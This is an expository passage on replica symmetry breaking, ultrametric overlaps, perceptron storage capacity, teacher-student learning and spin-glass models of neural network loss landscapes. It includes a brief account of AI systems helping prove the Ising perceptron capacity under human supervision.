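If one region has nearly all the weight, this probability is close to 1, and every pair of samples has the overlap typical of that region. If the weight is spread over exponentially many regions, the probability is practically zero, so all pairs come from different regions, and usually they again have a single typical overlap. Both cases are replica symmetric, although in the second a sampler that starts in one region may never reach the others.

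Winer and Hanin explain that replica symmetry breaks when a few regions have most of the weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, two samples fall in the same region with probability 0.38. Samples from the same region and samples from different regions have different overlaps, and both cases occur appreciably often. In the one-step solution, the probability that two samples fall in the same region, averaged over the frozen couplings, is $1-m$. One example is the random energy model of Ogure and Kabashima, where $m \approx 0.52$ at $\beta = 4$. This is the value of $n$ at which the logarithm of the average of $Z^n$ changed from a curve to a straight line. Two samples are therefore the same configuration with a probability of about 0.48.

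The weights of the regions vary from one set of couplings to another, even in very large systems. Each region's free energy is of order $N$, but a difference of order 1 between two regions is enough to change their relative weights appreciably. So when replica symmetry is broken, the overlap distribution of a single system is not self-averaging, as Advani and colleagues point out, and the replica method gives only its average over systems.

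The distribution also changes with temperature. Steinberg and colleagues sketch a landscape in which it has one peak at zero at high temperature, two peaks at intermediate temperature, and one peak near 1 at very low temperature, when all the samples are close to the lowest configuration. Similarly, in the one-step formula for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, the probability that two samples lie in different regions falls like $0.82/\beta$ at low temperature, and is about 8 per cent at $\beta = 10$.

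### Ultrametric distances

Under Parisi's nested grouping, the two smallest of the three overlaps among any three replicas are equal. The overlap between two replicas depends only on the level at which their groups join. If $a$ and $b$ belong to the same small group and $c$ belongs to another, then $a$ and $b$ must have the same overlap with $c$. The same argument applies if all three belong to different small groups, with $a$ and $b$ as the two whose groups join first.

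For spins, the squared distance between two configurations, divided by $N$, is $2(1-q)$. A larger overlap therefore means a shorter distance, and the two longest sides of every triangle are equal. In the numerical example, overlaps of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to distances of 0.63 and 1.26 in units of $\sqrt{N}$, so the possible triangles have sides (0.63, 0.63, 0.63), (0.63, 1.26, 1.26) or (1.26, 1.26, 1.26).

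The distances resemble those in a family tree, where two sisters are equally distant from a cousin because they share the same grandparents with that cousin. Mathematicians call such distances ultrametric, meaning that they satisfy $d(A,C)\le\max\{d(A,B),\,d(B,C)\}$. For ordinary distances, $d(A,C)$ can be as large as the sum of the other two. Zecchina and Perrupato note that the ultrametric condition holds with high probability for the regions of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. A replica-symmetric system also satisfies it, since all its triangles have three equal sides.

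### What mathematicians have proved

Guerra proved that every choice of $\mu$ in Parisi's formula gives an upper bound on $\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z$ in the limit of large $N$. Talagrand then proved the opposite inequality for the best choice of $\mu$, which established the formula for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at all temperatures. Guerra's bound and the one-step calculation together imply that, to leading order in $N$, the lowest energy in a typical system cannot be below about $-0.769N$, whatever the correct form of $Q$.

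These theorems concern the free energy and do not show that sampled configurations form a tree. Panchenko (2011) proved that in *The Parisi ultrametricity conjecture*. The proof starts from the Ghirlanda-Guerra identities, which give the distribution of the overlap between sample 1 and a new sample, conditional on the overlaps among the first $k$ samples. With probability $1/k$ the new overlap is an independent draw from the overall overlap distribution, and with probability $1/k$ each it equals one of sample 1's $k-1$ earlier overlaps.

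In a one-step system with $m = 0.4$, two samples fall in the same region with probability 0.6. If they do, the identities imply that a third sample falls in that region with probability $\frac12 + \frac12(0.6) = 0.8$. The probability is higher because a region that contains two samples tends to have a large weight.

Panchenko proved that these identities force the overlaps to be ultrametric, without assuming, as earlier proofs had, that the overlap takes only finitely many values. Adding a random term to the energy, too small to change the free energy per spin, can make the identities hold. According to *Introduction to the SK model* (2014), the same term makes all the overlaps non-negative, which removes the duplication between $s$ and $-s$. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) states that the identities and ultrametricity together determine the joint distribution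 of all the overlaps from the distribution of a single one, so Parisi's function $q(x)$ contains all the information about them.

It took longer to prove that the breaking is full. *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025) proves it just below the critical temperature. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) extends the proof to every $\beta$ above 1 with no external field. The Parisi measure fills the interval from 0 to some largest overlap and has an atom (a single value with positive probability) at the upper end. Models of two-valued spins that interact in groups of three or more behave differently. *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026) reports a recent proof that their symmetry first breaks in one step as the temperature falls, and becomes fully broken only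 at a lower temperature.

### Sine networks

Winer and Hanin looked for replica symmetry breaking in random networks with sampled inputs. They gave every overlap matrix Parisi's form with a fixed number of steps and solved the saddle-point equations with the zipper method.

Winer and Hanin used 50 steps for a network with one hidden layer and sine activations. Below $\beta \approx 4.5$ all the overlaps were equal, so the solution was symmetric even though the matrix allowed many values. Above $\beta \approx 4.5$ the overlaps spread out, and at $\beta = 7.1$ the function $q(x)$ has two flat parts with a rising part between them. The flat parts mean that two particular overlaps are common, and the rising part means that intermediate overlaps also occur. Winer and Hanin say this appears to be full replica symmetry breaking. If so, for a typical draw of the weights, the inputs with very negative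 outputs would form a few separate clusters, arranged like a family tree.

The evidence is numerical and assumes Parisi's form from the start. One can partly check it when the hidden layer is much wider than the input, because the output is then a Gaussian landscape. Let $r$ be the ratio of the hidden width to the input dimension, $K(q)$ the kernel as a function of the overlap between two inputs of fixed length, and $c$ the difference between an input's squared length per dimension and its overlap with another sampled input. Repeating the stability calculation for this landscape gives the condition

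$$\beta^2 r\,K''(q)\,c^2 \le 1 .$$

For a linear network, $K''$ is zero, so the condition always holds. For sine activations, $K(q)$ is proportional to $\sinh q$. In the solution of the symmetric equations, the condition fails once $q$ exceeds 1.2, at $\beta\sqrt r \approx 2.6$, so the symmetry breaks in this limit too. If Winer and Hanin's two layers were equally wide, their threshold of 4.5 is considerably higher than this Gaussian estimate.

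However, in the wide limit the breaking is not full. Wherever $q(x)$ rises continuously, the left-hand side of the stability condition has to equal exactly 1 at each overlap, with a suitably generalised $c$. This requirement determines the cumulative probability:

$$x(q) = \frac{K'''(q)}{2\beta\sqrt r\,K''(q)^{3/2}} .$$

For sine activations this is proportional to $\cosh q/\sinh^{3/2}q$, which decreases as $q$ grows. A cumulative probability cannot decrease, so $q(x)$ has no rising part and the symmetry breaks in one step. If the full breaking in Winer and Hanin's solution is real, it must depend on the hidden layer having a similar width to the input. This is possible, since Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and Fyodorov found symmetric, one-step and fully broken phases in a closely related landscape of random waves, depending on the ratio of waves to dimensions and the strength of the parabolic confinement.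 But it is hard to tell a steep rise from a jump using a staircase with 50 fixed steps, so the evidence for full breaking would be stronger if the rising part survived as the number of steps increased.

### Tanh and ReLU networks

Shallow tanh and ReLU networks stayed replica symmetric at every temperature that Winer and Hanin tried, and their equations for deep networks with shaped activations also gave replica-symmetric solutions. These networks can still have several local minima. Winer and Hanin's picture of a random tanh network on a two-dimensional sphere of inputs shows several, one clearly deeper than the rest.

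A small difference in depth is enough to make shallower minima irrelevant to the Gibbs distribution. Suppose two valleys have the same shape, but the output at the bottom of one is higher by $0.05N$. At $\beta = 1$, the weight of the shallower valley relative to the deeper one is $e^{-0.05N}$, which is about $5\times10^{-5}$ for $N = 200$ and $10^{-217}$ for $N = 10{,}000$. Almost all samples therefore come from the deeper valley, and all pairs have the same overlap. Gradient descent can still end in the shallower valley. Counting minima requires other methods, and Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine and Fyodorov caution that it is not obvious that the number of critical points changes where the symmetry breaks.

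The result for ReLU may also depend on the range of temperatures. In the limit of a very wide hidden layer, the stability condition fails for ReLU once the cosine between two sampled inputs exceeds about 0.94, at $\beta\sqrt r \approx 5.9$. In this case $x(q)$ increases with $q$, which allows full replica symmetry breaking. ReLU networks with wide hidden layers should therefore lose replica symmetry at low enough temperature. This happens because the kink in the activation function makes the kernel's second derivative diverge for nearly parallel inputs. Networks with layers of similar width might have a different threshold or none.

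All these results are for sampled inputs. Replica symmetry can also break among weight vectors sampled for fixed training data, but determining whether it does requires a separate calculation with a different energy.

### The parallelogram argument

Winer and Hanin point out that ultrametric distances conflict with a well-known property of language models. These models represent each word by a vector. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so the four vectors approximately form a parallelogram.

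A parallelogram cannot be ultrametric. If its corners are $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ in order, then

$$AC^2 + BD^2 = 2\,(AB^2 + BC^2).$$

At least one diagonal therefore has a squared length of $AB^2 + BC^2$ or more, so it is longer than either side. The triangle formed by that diagonal and two sides is not ultrametric, because it has only one longest side instead of two.

In a numerical example, each word is a vector of length 1 with three perpendicular components. Their squared lengths are 0.5 for a component common to all the words, 0.2 for gender and 0.3 for royalty. The gender and royalty components can be positive or negative. "Man" then has an overlap of 0.6 with "woman", 0.4 with "king" and 0 with "queen", and the overlap between "woman" and "queen" is 0.4. Among "man", "woman" and "queen", the two smallest overlaps are 0 and 0.4, so they differ. A family tree would have to divide the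 words by one attribute before the other. If it divided them by royalty first, "man" would be equally far from "king" and "queen", but its overlaps with them are 0.4 and 0.

Real word vectors satisfy the analogy only approximately, but this hardly weakens the conflict with ultrametricity. In the example, some of the overlaps would have to change by at least 0.2 to become ultrametric. The conflict is slight only when one side of the parallelogram is much shorter than the other. For instance, a rectangle with sides 0.1 and 1 has diagonals of 1.005, nearly the length of its longer side.

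The ultrametricity theorem is hard to apply to words because it describes independent samples from a Gibbs distribution, which here are inputs that give an untrained network an unusually negative output. Words are inputs that people chose, and training has shaped their vectors. Even if the Gibbs samples are perfectly ultrametric, there is no reason to expect word vectors to have the same geometry.

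Random networks also keep such overlaps non-ultrametric when the inputs are fixed. According to the kernel recursion, a wide, untrained ReLU layer with random weights maps the four example vectors' overlaps of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to cosines of 0.68, 0.54 and 0.32. The four activation vectors no longer form an exact parallelogram, but they are not ultrametric either, because the two smallest cosines still differ.

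The argument also applies to replica-symmetric systems. All pairs of Gibbs samples in such a system are equally far apart, so any four samples form a tetrahedron and therefore cannot form a parallelogram.

The argument rules out one theory, in which a trained model's concepts correspond to the dominant regions of a Gibbs distribution with Parisi's structure. Winer and Hanin could not search all possible overlap matrices, and checked only that the Parisi solution has no instability towards parallelograms. One could test the theory directly by sampling inputs from a trained network's Gibbs distribution and measuring the overlaps within groups of three.

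## Overlaps between weight vectors when the data are frozen

In a learning problem, the training data stay fixed while the weights vary, so the replicas are weight vectors that share the same data. Physicists have used replicas this way since Elizabeth Gardner's work in 1988, and most replica calculations for neural networks are of this kind.

### Gardner's volume

A perceptron, in this literature, is a single neuron. It has a weight vector $w$ and gives an input $\xi$ the label $\operatorname{sign}(w\cdot\xi)$. Suppose that we want it to reproduce $P = \alpha N$ random labels $y^\mu = \pm1$ for $P$ random Gaussian patterns $\xi^\mu$. A weight vector of length $\sqrt N$ fits the data if all its stabilities

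$$\Delta^\mu = \frac{y^\mu\, w\cdot\xi^\mu}{\sqrt N}$$

are positive. In the language of the Gibbs distribution, the energy is the number of wrong labels, and at infinite $\beta$ only the weight vectors with no errors remain. The partition function $Z$ is the fraction of the sphere that they occupy, known as the Gardner volume.

Each pattern rules out half of the sphere, so the average of $Z$ is exactly $2^{-P}$. This annealed average never vanishes and does not show a limit on how many patterns the perceptron can store, and calculating the typical volume requires replicas.

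$Z^n$ is the probability that $n$ weight vectors, chosen independently and uniformly from the sphere, all fit the data. If we hold these vectors fixed and average over one pattern, their $n$ stabilities are jointly Gaussian with covariance $Q_{ab} = w^a\cdot w^b/N$. This is the same step as in the kernel recursion, except that the weights and the inputs have exchanged roles. The patterns are independent, so

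$$\mathbb{E}Z^n = \int dQ\; \exp N\Big[\tfrac12\log\det Q + \alpha\log\Pr(u_1\ge0,\dots,u_n\ge0)\Big], \qquad u\sim\mathcal{N}(0,Q).$$

The first term counts the sets of $n$ vectors with overlaps $Q$, and the second is the probability that all of them fit. If every pair of distinct replicas has the same overlap $q$, letting $n$ go to 0 gives

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \min_q\Big[\tfrac12\log(1-q) + \frac{q}{2(1-q)} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\log H\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;z\Big)\Big],$$

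where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. The minimising $q$ is the typical overlap between two solutions. With no data it is 0. It reaches 0.5 at $\alpha \approx 0.84$, where the typical volume is about $e^{-0.69N}$ and the average volume $e^{-0.58N}$. At $\alpha \approx 1.70$ it is 0.9.

To find where the solutions run out, we let $q$ approach 1. For positive $z$, $\log H$ is then close to $-qz^2/(2(1-q))$, and for negative $z$ it is negligible. Averaging over $z$ gives $-q/(4(1-q))$, so the bracket behaves like

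$$\frac{1-\alpha/2}{2(1-q)} .$$

For $\alpha$ below 2 this grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, and the minimum lies at a smaller $q$. At $\alpha = 2$ the minimum reaches $q = 1$, where the solutions have shrunk to a single direction and the logarithm of the volume goes to minus infinity. Thomas Cover obtained the same capacity without replicas in 1965 by counting labellings. A perceptron can produce exactly half of all possible labellings of $2N$ patterns in general position.

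Physicists often require a margin, $\Delta^\mu \ge \kappa$, so that small changes to a pattern do not change its label. The same limit gives the capacity $1/\mathbb{E}[(\kappa-z)_+^2]$, which is about 0.52 for $\kappa = 1$. The subscript means that negative values count as zero. Replica symmetry is valid when $\kappa \ge 0$ because the allowed weights form one convex region. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that mathematicians used this convexity to prove the capacity formula for all $\kappa \ge 0$. The region is not convex when the margin is negative.

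The result also shows how much Hopfield's memory could be improved. Gabrié and colleagues explain that storing patterns as fixed points constrains each neuron's incoming couplings separately, so each neuron is a perceptron. If the couplings need not be symmetric, a network of $N$ neurons can therefore store up to about $2N$ patterns, compared with $0.138N$ under Hopfield's rule.

### Binary weights

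If each weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$, then $Z$ counts solutions. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, go through this case step by step. Only the first term of the exponent changes, and the entropy per weight becomes

$$\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log Z = \operatorname*{extr}_{q,\Gamma}\Big[\mathbb{E}_z\log 2\cosh(\sqrt\Gamma z) - \tfrac12\Gamma(1-q) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\log H\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;z\Big)\Big].$$

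Here $\Gamma$ is the off-diagonal entry of the dual matrix, and "extr" means the value at the stationary point. Setting the derivative with respect to $\Gamma$ to zero gives $q = \mathbb{E}\tanh^2(\sqrt\Gamma z)$, which is the cavity equation of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with $\Gamma$ in place of $\beta^2q$.

The overlap now reaches 1 at $\alpha = 4/\pi \approx 1.27$, and *Uniqueness of Replica-symmetric Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (2025) proves that the equations have exactly one solution up to that point and none beyond it. However, 1.27 cannot be the capacity, because a perceptron with $N$ binary weights holds only $N$ bits and so cannot reproduce $1.27N$ random labels. The entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of solutions, falls to zero at $\alpha \approx 0.833$ and is negative above that, which is impossible if any solutions exist. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard therefore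 proposed 0.833 as the capacity.

As the load approaches capacity, the spherical perceptron's solutions draw together until they coincide, whereas the binary perceptron's solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights when the last of them disappear. Typical binary solutions are also isolated from one another, according to Gabrié and colleagues. Replica symmetry still holds because there are exponentially many solutions below capacity, so two sampled solutions almost never coincide.

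### Proofs of the capacity and the free energy

The usual way to prove a threshold is to compute the mean and variance of the number of solutions. For binary weights, the mean is $2^{N-P}$, which stays above 1 until $\alpha = 1$. Huang explains that this mean is misleading because the solutions cluster around a centre that is different for each dataset, and rare datasets with an unusual centre dominate the mean. Jian Ding and Nike Sun avoided this problem in 2018 by fixing an approximation to the centre before counting, and proved that the capacity is at least 0.833. Huang proved the matching upper bound. But each proof assumed that a certain explicit function never becomes positive, which plots suggested but nobody had proved.

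Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions, completing the proof. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian patterns and patterns of plus and minus ones. The verification uses interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed error bound through every operation. For Huang's function of two variables, the proof divides most of the region into several thousand cells and certifies the function's sign on each. This cannot work at the maximum, where the function is exactly zero, so along every ray from that point the proof bounds the function from above by a curve that starts at zero with zero slope and bends downwards.

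AI systems did most of this work. Shmalo set the goal and supervised, Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical structure and wrote most of the code, and OpenAI's Codex audited it and completed the remaining checks. Independent cross-checks caught two wrong formulas. Interval arithmetic could not have caught them, because it guarantees only that the computer evaluates a formula correctly.

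A more general problem is to find the free energy when each pattern contributes an arbitrary factor $U(\Delta^\mu)$ to the Gibbs weight, for example a penalty for each error instead of a ban. Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Free energy fluctuations of symmetric perceptron models up to and including criticality*, call this a significant open problem that two OpenAI papers resolved in 2026. For binary weights, the formula reads, in the notation of Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*,

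$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\mathbb{E}\log\frac{Z}{2^N} = \inf_{q}\,\sup_{h}\Big[\alpha V[q] + \ell[h] + \frac12\int_0^1 q(u)h(u)\,du\Big].$$

The increasing function $q(u)$ is Parisi's description of the overlaps between weight vectors, and $h(u)$ is the corresponding description of the dual matrix. $V[q]$ is the contribution of one pattern and $\ell[h]$ is the contribution of one weight. Both are computed with Parisi's nested averages. If $q(u)$ and $h(u)$ are constant, the formula reduces to Gardner's. Franchini and colleagues arrived at the same expression by a cavity argument, adding one weight and a proportional number of patterns at a time.

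The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick formula needs only one function, because there the overlaps determine the dual matrix explicitly. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, explain where the second function comes from. They gradually replace the stabilities with independent Gaussian variables, and the free energy obeys a differential equation along the way. At the end, the weights and the patterns no longer interact, so the free energy is a sum of two separate terms. The classical formulas for solving such differential equations require convexity that this one lacks, but Chen and Mourrat prove that convexity of the weights' term alone is enough, whatever $U$ is. Their complete proof covers a restricted class of $U$, and they identify the steps missing for the rest.

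If a perceptron's constraint is $|\Delta^\mu| \le \kappa$, then $-w$ is a solution whenever $w$ is, so the solutions are centred at zero. The annealed average is then enough to give the right capacity, which is about 1.82 for binary weights and $\kappa = 1$. Du and colleagues show how little $\log Z$ varies between datasets in models with this symmetry. At $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, their formula gives a variance of 0.35 however large $N$ is. In some related models, the variance grows like $\frac16\log N$ at the edge of the region where the annealed average holds, as it does in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at its critical temperature. GPT-6 Astra proved some of the lemmas in their paper.

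### Learning from a teacher

Random labels test memory, and there is nothing to generalise from. To study generalisation, physicists let a second perceptron, the teacher, label the patterns with its own weights $w^*$. The student sees the patterns and labels but not $w^*$. The calculation then involves one more overlap,

$$r = \frac1N\, w\cdot w^*,$$

between the student and the teacher.

This number fixes the generalisation error, the probability that the student mislabels a new random input. Each perceptron divides the input space by a plane perpendicular to its weight vector. The two disagree on inputs that lie between the planes, and if the angle between the weight vectors is $\theta$, these make up a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of all directions. Since $r = \cos\theta$,

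$$\epsilon = \frac1\pi\arccos r .$$

An overlap of 0 gives an error of one half, 0.5 gives one third, and 0.9 still gives about 14 per cent.

For binary weights, the theory predicts a sudden jump in the overlap between student and teacher. Lucibello and Malatesta consider a student chosen at random from all those that fit the data. Up to $\alpha \approx 1.245$, there are exponentially many such students, and their typical overlap with the teacher is less than 1. Beyond that value, only the teacher remains, and the error given by the equations drops from about 26 per cent to zero. The stationary point with the larger error persists until $\alpha \approx 1.49$, but it no longer describes a typical student.

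### Why a well-informed student is replica symmetric

The Nishimori condition, which guarantees replica symmetry when one infers a network's input from its output, also applies to a student that knows the distribution of the teacher's weights and the rule that produced the labels. It follows from two ways of writing the joint probability of the teacher and the data $D$,

$$P(w^*)\,P(D\,|\,w^*) = P(D)\,P(w^*\,|\,D).$$

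On the right side, the data are drawn first, and the teacher is then drawn from the student's posterior distribution. The student-teacher overlap therefore has the same distribution as the overlap between two students, so $q = r$.

Equal distributions alone do not rule out replica symmetry breaking, since both overlaps could take several values. Giving the student a weak hint, such as a very noisy copy of $w^*$, excludes this. The mean overlap with the teacher rises with the strength of the hint at a rate of roughly $N$ times the variance of the overlap. Because the overlap cannot exceed 1, the variance must be tiny for almost every hint strength. The student's overlap with the teacher is then close to a single value, and by the Nishimori condition so is the overlap between students. The hint also removes exact symmetries, such as the freedom to relabel hidden neurons, which would otherwise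 allow several overlaps.

Gabrié and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Jean Barbier and co-workers with proving the whole replica-symmetric picture for the perceptron in this matched setting. With random labels the condition fails because there is no teacher, so $r$ is 0 while $q$ is positive. It also fails for a student that makes wrong assumptions about the teacher, and for one that minimises a loss instead of sampling from the posterior. A convex loss can still guarantee replica symmetry in such cases. If the setting is not matched and the loss is not convex, one has to check whether the symmetry breaks.

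### Multilayer networks near interpolation

A perceptron with input dimension $d$ has $d$ weights, while the number of weights in a multilayer perceptron whose hidden layers are about as wide as the input dimension grows like $d^2$. Earlier theories avoided the case in which the amount of data also grows like $d^2$. They assumed a narrow hidden layer, a linear or quadratic activation function, or so little data relative to the width that the network behaved like a kernel method, which predicts from fixed similarities between inputs.

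Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, treat this case for a student that matches its teacher, with general activation functions and any fixed number of layers. They predict the lowest achievable error for a given amount of data. With enough data, the network specialises, meaning its hidden neurons align with individual neurons of the teacher. This happens through phase transitions, first in layers near the input and later in deeper ones. Within a layer, some neurons specialise before others. Deeper teachers are harder to learn.

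They checked the theory on networks with $d = 150$ and one hidden layer of 75 neurons, sampling the student's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to propose large moves. The measured errors agreed with the predicted curves for ReLU and tanh activations. A model that trained only a readout on about 34,000 fixed random features, three times the network's parameter count, did worse.

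Because the sampler started close to the teacher, the test supports the predicted optimum but does not show that training from scratch would reach it. In other experiments, Barbier and colleagues found that practical algorithms can get stuck in worse solutions, which the theory also predicts. Whether this happens depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its readout weights are discrete. Replica symmetry follows from the Nishimori condition here because the student is matched. The success of a symmetric theory in this setting is therefore little evidence about whether replica symmetry holds when an ordinary network trains on real data.

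Overlaps between inputs are important as a network approaches specialisation. If the network's width is much larger than the number of training examples, the network reduces to its Gaussian-process limit, a kernel method that uses only the lengths and overlaps of the inputs. Near interpolation, the network can outperform the best kernel once it has enough data, because it recovers the teacher's weights, which no fixed measure of similarity between inputs can do.

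### Committee machines

Kernels appear in these calculations in a second way. A committee machine has one hidden layer, and only the weights into that layer are trainable. To compare a student with a teacher, one averages over a new random input. The preactivations $u$ and $u^*$ of corresponding hidden neurons are then jointly Gaussian, with the overlap of their weight vectors as covariance. The comparison therefore requires the average $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(u)\sigma(u^*)]$. Because $w\cdot x$ is symmetric in $w$ and $x$, this average is the same function as the kernel, evaluated at the overlap between weight vectors instead of inputs.

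Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, use this for a network in which each hidden neuron sees its own separate part of the input. The activation is the error function, for which the kernel of two weight vectors with $|w|^2$ equal to their dimension and overlap $r$ is $\frac2\pi\arcsin(2r/3)$. When there are many hidden neurons, the probability that the student gets the sign of the teacher's output wrong is

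$$\epsilon = \frac1\pi\arccos\frac{\arcsin(2r/3)}{\arcsin(2/3)} .$$

At $r = 0.9$ this is 15.6 per cent, slightly more than for a single perceptron. The formula is the same as the perceptron's, except that the cosine between the two outputs replaces the cosine between the two weight vectors.

Their student minimises a squared error plus a penalty $\frac\lambda2|w|^2$, so neither convexity nor the Nishimori condition guarantees replica symmetry. In regression, the teacher provides its real-valued output, and the replica-symmetric solution described every case they examined. In classification, the teacher provides only the sign of its output, and for small $\lambda$ the symmetry breaks at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, the network enters a symmetric phase again, and its error drops sharply as it recovers the teacher. This last change is a sudden jump at $\lambda = 0.001$ and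 gradual at larger $\lambda$.

In the broken phase, the full solution has a continuous range of overlaps. Annesi and colleagues approximated it with one-step breaking, which changed the quantities of interest only slightly. Gradient descent on networks with 2,000 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, averaged over 20 runs, agreed well with the predictions even in this phase. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the theory describes the lowest values of the loss, and gradient descent could have stopped well above them in a landscape with many separate valleys.

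The theory has been used to test the popular idea that flat minima generalise better. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss at a minimum. A second replica calculation yields the distribution of its eigenvalues, and the largest, smallest and average eigenvalues each serve as a measure of flatness. The test was whether the minimum became flatter as more data reduced the error. In regression this held for the largest and average eigenvalues, but for the smallest only when the network had more weights than training examples. In classification it held reliably only when the weights greatly outnumbered the examples, and in some of the other phases the relation reversed. Flatness is therefore not a general measure of generalisation even in this simple network.

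### What efficient algorithms can reach

When replica symmetry breaks, the lowest loss and the loss that an algorithm can find in a reasonable time may differ. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, study both for data in which the label depends on the input only through a few unknown directions. The simplest case is

$$y = \sqrt\lambda\,\varphi(w^*\cdot x) + \text{noise}.$$

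Here $\lambda$ is the signal strength. The learner does not know $\varphi$. It picks its own activation function $\sigma$ and looks for the unit vector $w$ that makes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ correlate best with the labels.

Let $\alpha$ again be the number of examples divided by the input dimension. Earlier work suggests that above a certain threshold in $\alpha$, there is one best $w$, which correlates with $w^*$ and which standard algorithms find. Below the threshold, many well-separated solutions can be almost equally good, which is the situation replica symmetry breaking describes. The best solutions may also be unrelated to $w^*$, or algorithms may be unable to find them.

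Montanari and Zhou use replicas to derive a Parisi-type formula for the best achievable fit, which they state as a conjecture. They also study an algorithm that first finds a direction correlated with $w^*$, if it can, and then improves the fit in many small steps. They prove exactly what training and test errors it reaches in large systems. In the simplest case, its training performance also follows from a Parisi-type formula, but one that optimises over a larger class of functions. In related spin glasses, this class includes functions $x(q)$ that decrease somewhere, which cannot be cumulative probabilities. If the optimum over the larger class is an increasing function, the algorithm reaches the true optimum, and otherwise it falls short. Montanari and Zhou expect that no efficient algorithm does better, but they do not prove this.

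Their numerical example has a ReLU teacher and a learner with the wrong activation function, $\sigma(x) = x + \sqrt2(x^2-1)$, in the limit of many examples and a weak signal. Projected gradient descent, which returns $w$ to unit length after each step, had errors close to those predicted for their algorithm. Both methods had a substantially higher test error than a message-passing method that uses the correct model of the data. Part of the extra error from this mismatch is statistical, because a learner that maximises the wrong correlation would not in general recover $w^*$ as well as possible even with unlimited computing time.

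## Replica symmetry breaking as a theory of deep networks

Replica symmetry breaks in some small learning problems, such as classification by a tree committee machine with a weak penalty on its weights. Several researchers have looked to spin glasses for a more general theory of deep learning. They argue, roughly, that a deep network has an enormous number of competing solutions. Replica symmetry breaking is the best-developed theory of systems with many competing states, so on this view it should describe how the solutions are arranged. That arrangement should explain why training succeeds and why trained networks generalise.

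The number of weight solutions is indeed enormous, since relabelling the neurons in a hidden layer of 512 gives about $10^{1166}$ weight vectors that compute the same function. But replica symmetry breaks only when a few regions have most of the probability under the Gibbs distribution, and the binary perceptron is replica symmetric despite having exponentially many separate solutions. The argument also assumes that training finds solutions typical of the Gibbs distribution. How well solutions generalise depends on their overlap with the teacher, which their overlaps with each other do not in general determine. The two kinds of overlap agree when the student's prior matches the distribution the teacher was drawn from, but this condition also guarantees replica symmetry.

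### The loss as a spherical spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wanted to explain why large networks reach similar test errors from different starting points. The variables they compare are weights. They take a ReLU network with $H$ layers of weights and one output, and write the output as a sum over all paths from an input component to the output:

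$$Y \propto \sum_{\text{paths } p} X_p\, A_p \prod_{k=1}^{H} w^{(k)}_p .$$

Here $X_p$ is the input component where the path starts, $w_p^{(k)}$ is the weight on its $k$th step, and $A_p$ is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. This formula is exact, but Choromanska and colleagues make several assumptions that real networks violate to turn it into a spin glass.

| Assumption | In an actual ReLU network |
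|---|---|
| The values $X_p$ are independent Gaussians for different paths. | All paths that start at the same input component have the same value. |
| Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the input. | The input and the weights determine which paths are active. |
| A set of $\Lambda$ distinct weights can replace all the weights, where $\Lambda^H$ is the number of paths. | With 100 inputs, 500 hidden neurons and one output, there are 50,500 weights, but $\Lambda$ is only 224. |
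| Every ordered product of $H$ of these weights occurs equally often. | Each path takes exactly one weight from each layer, so most products never occur. |
| The squared weights have a fixed sum. | Training can change the length of the weight vector. |
| With the hinge loss, which is zero for examples classified with enough margin, whether an example adds to the loss is independent of the output. | The output decides whether it does. |

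The loss then becomes, apart from constants,

$$\mathcal L(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\, w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_i w_i^2 = 1 .$$

This is a spherical spin glass with interactions among $H$ components. For $H \ge 3$ its replica symmetry breaks in one step at low temperature. However, the explanation of training uses a count of critical points rather than replica symmetry breaking. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý obtained this count from random-matrix theory.

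For $H = 3$, the lowest energy is about $-1.657\Lambda$. In a large system, almost all local minima lie between this value and $-1.633\Lambda$, within 1.5 per cent of the lowest energy. Saddle points with only a few downhill directions lie in the same band. The mean number of minima grows like $e^{0.013\Lambda}$ and the mean number of critical points of all kinds like $e^{0.347\Lambda}$, so nearly all critical points are saddles at higher energies. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent gets past these saddles and stops near the top of the band. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long, but they think it is not worth finding because it often overfits.

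They tested this by training 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on images of handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. After rescaling, test losses varied less among wider networks, and the energies that gradient descent reached varied less in larger simulated spin glasses. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 in the narrowest networks to 0.41 in the widest, which supports the view that the lowest training loss is not worth searching for.

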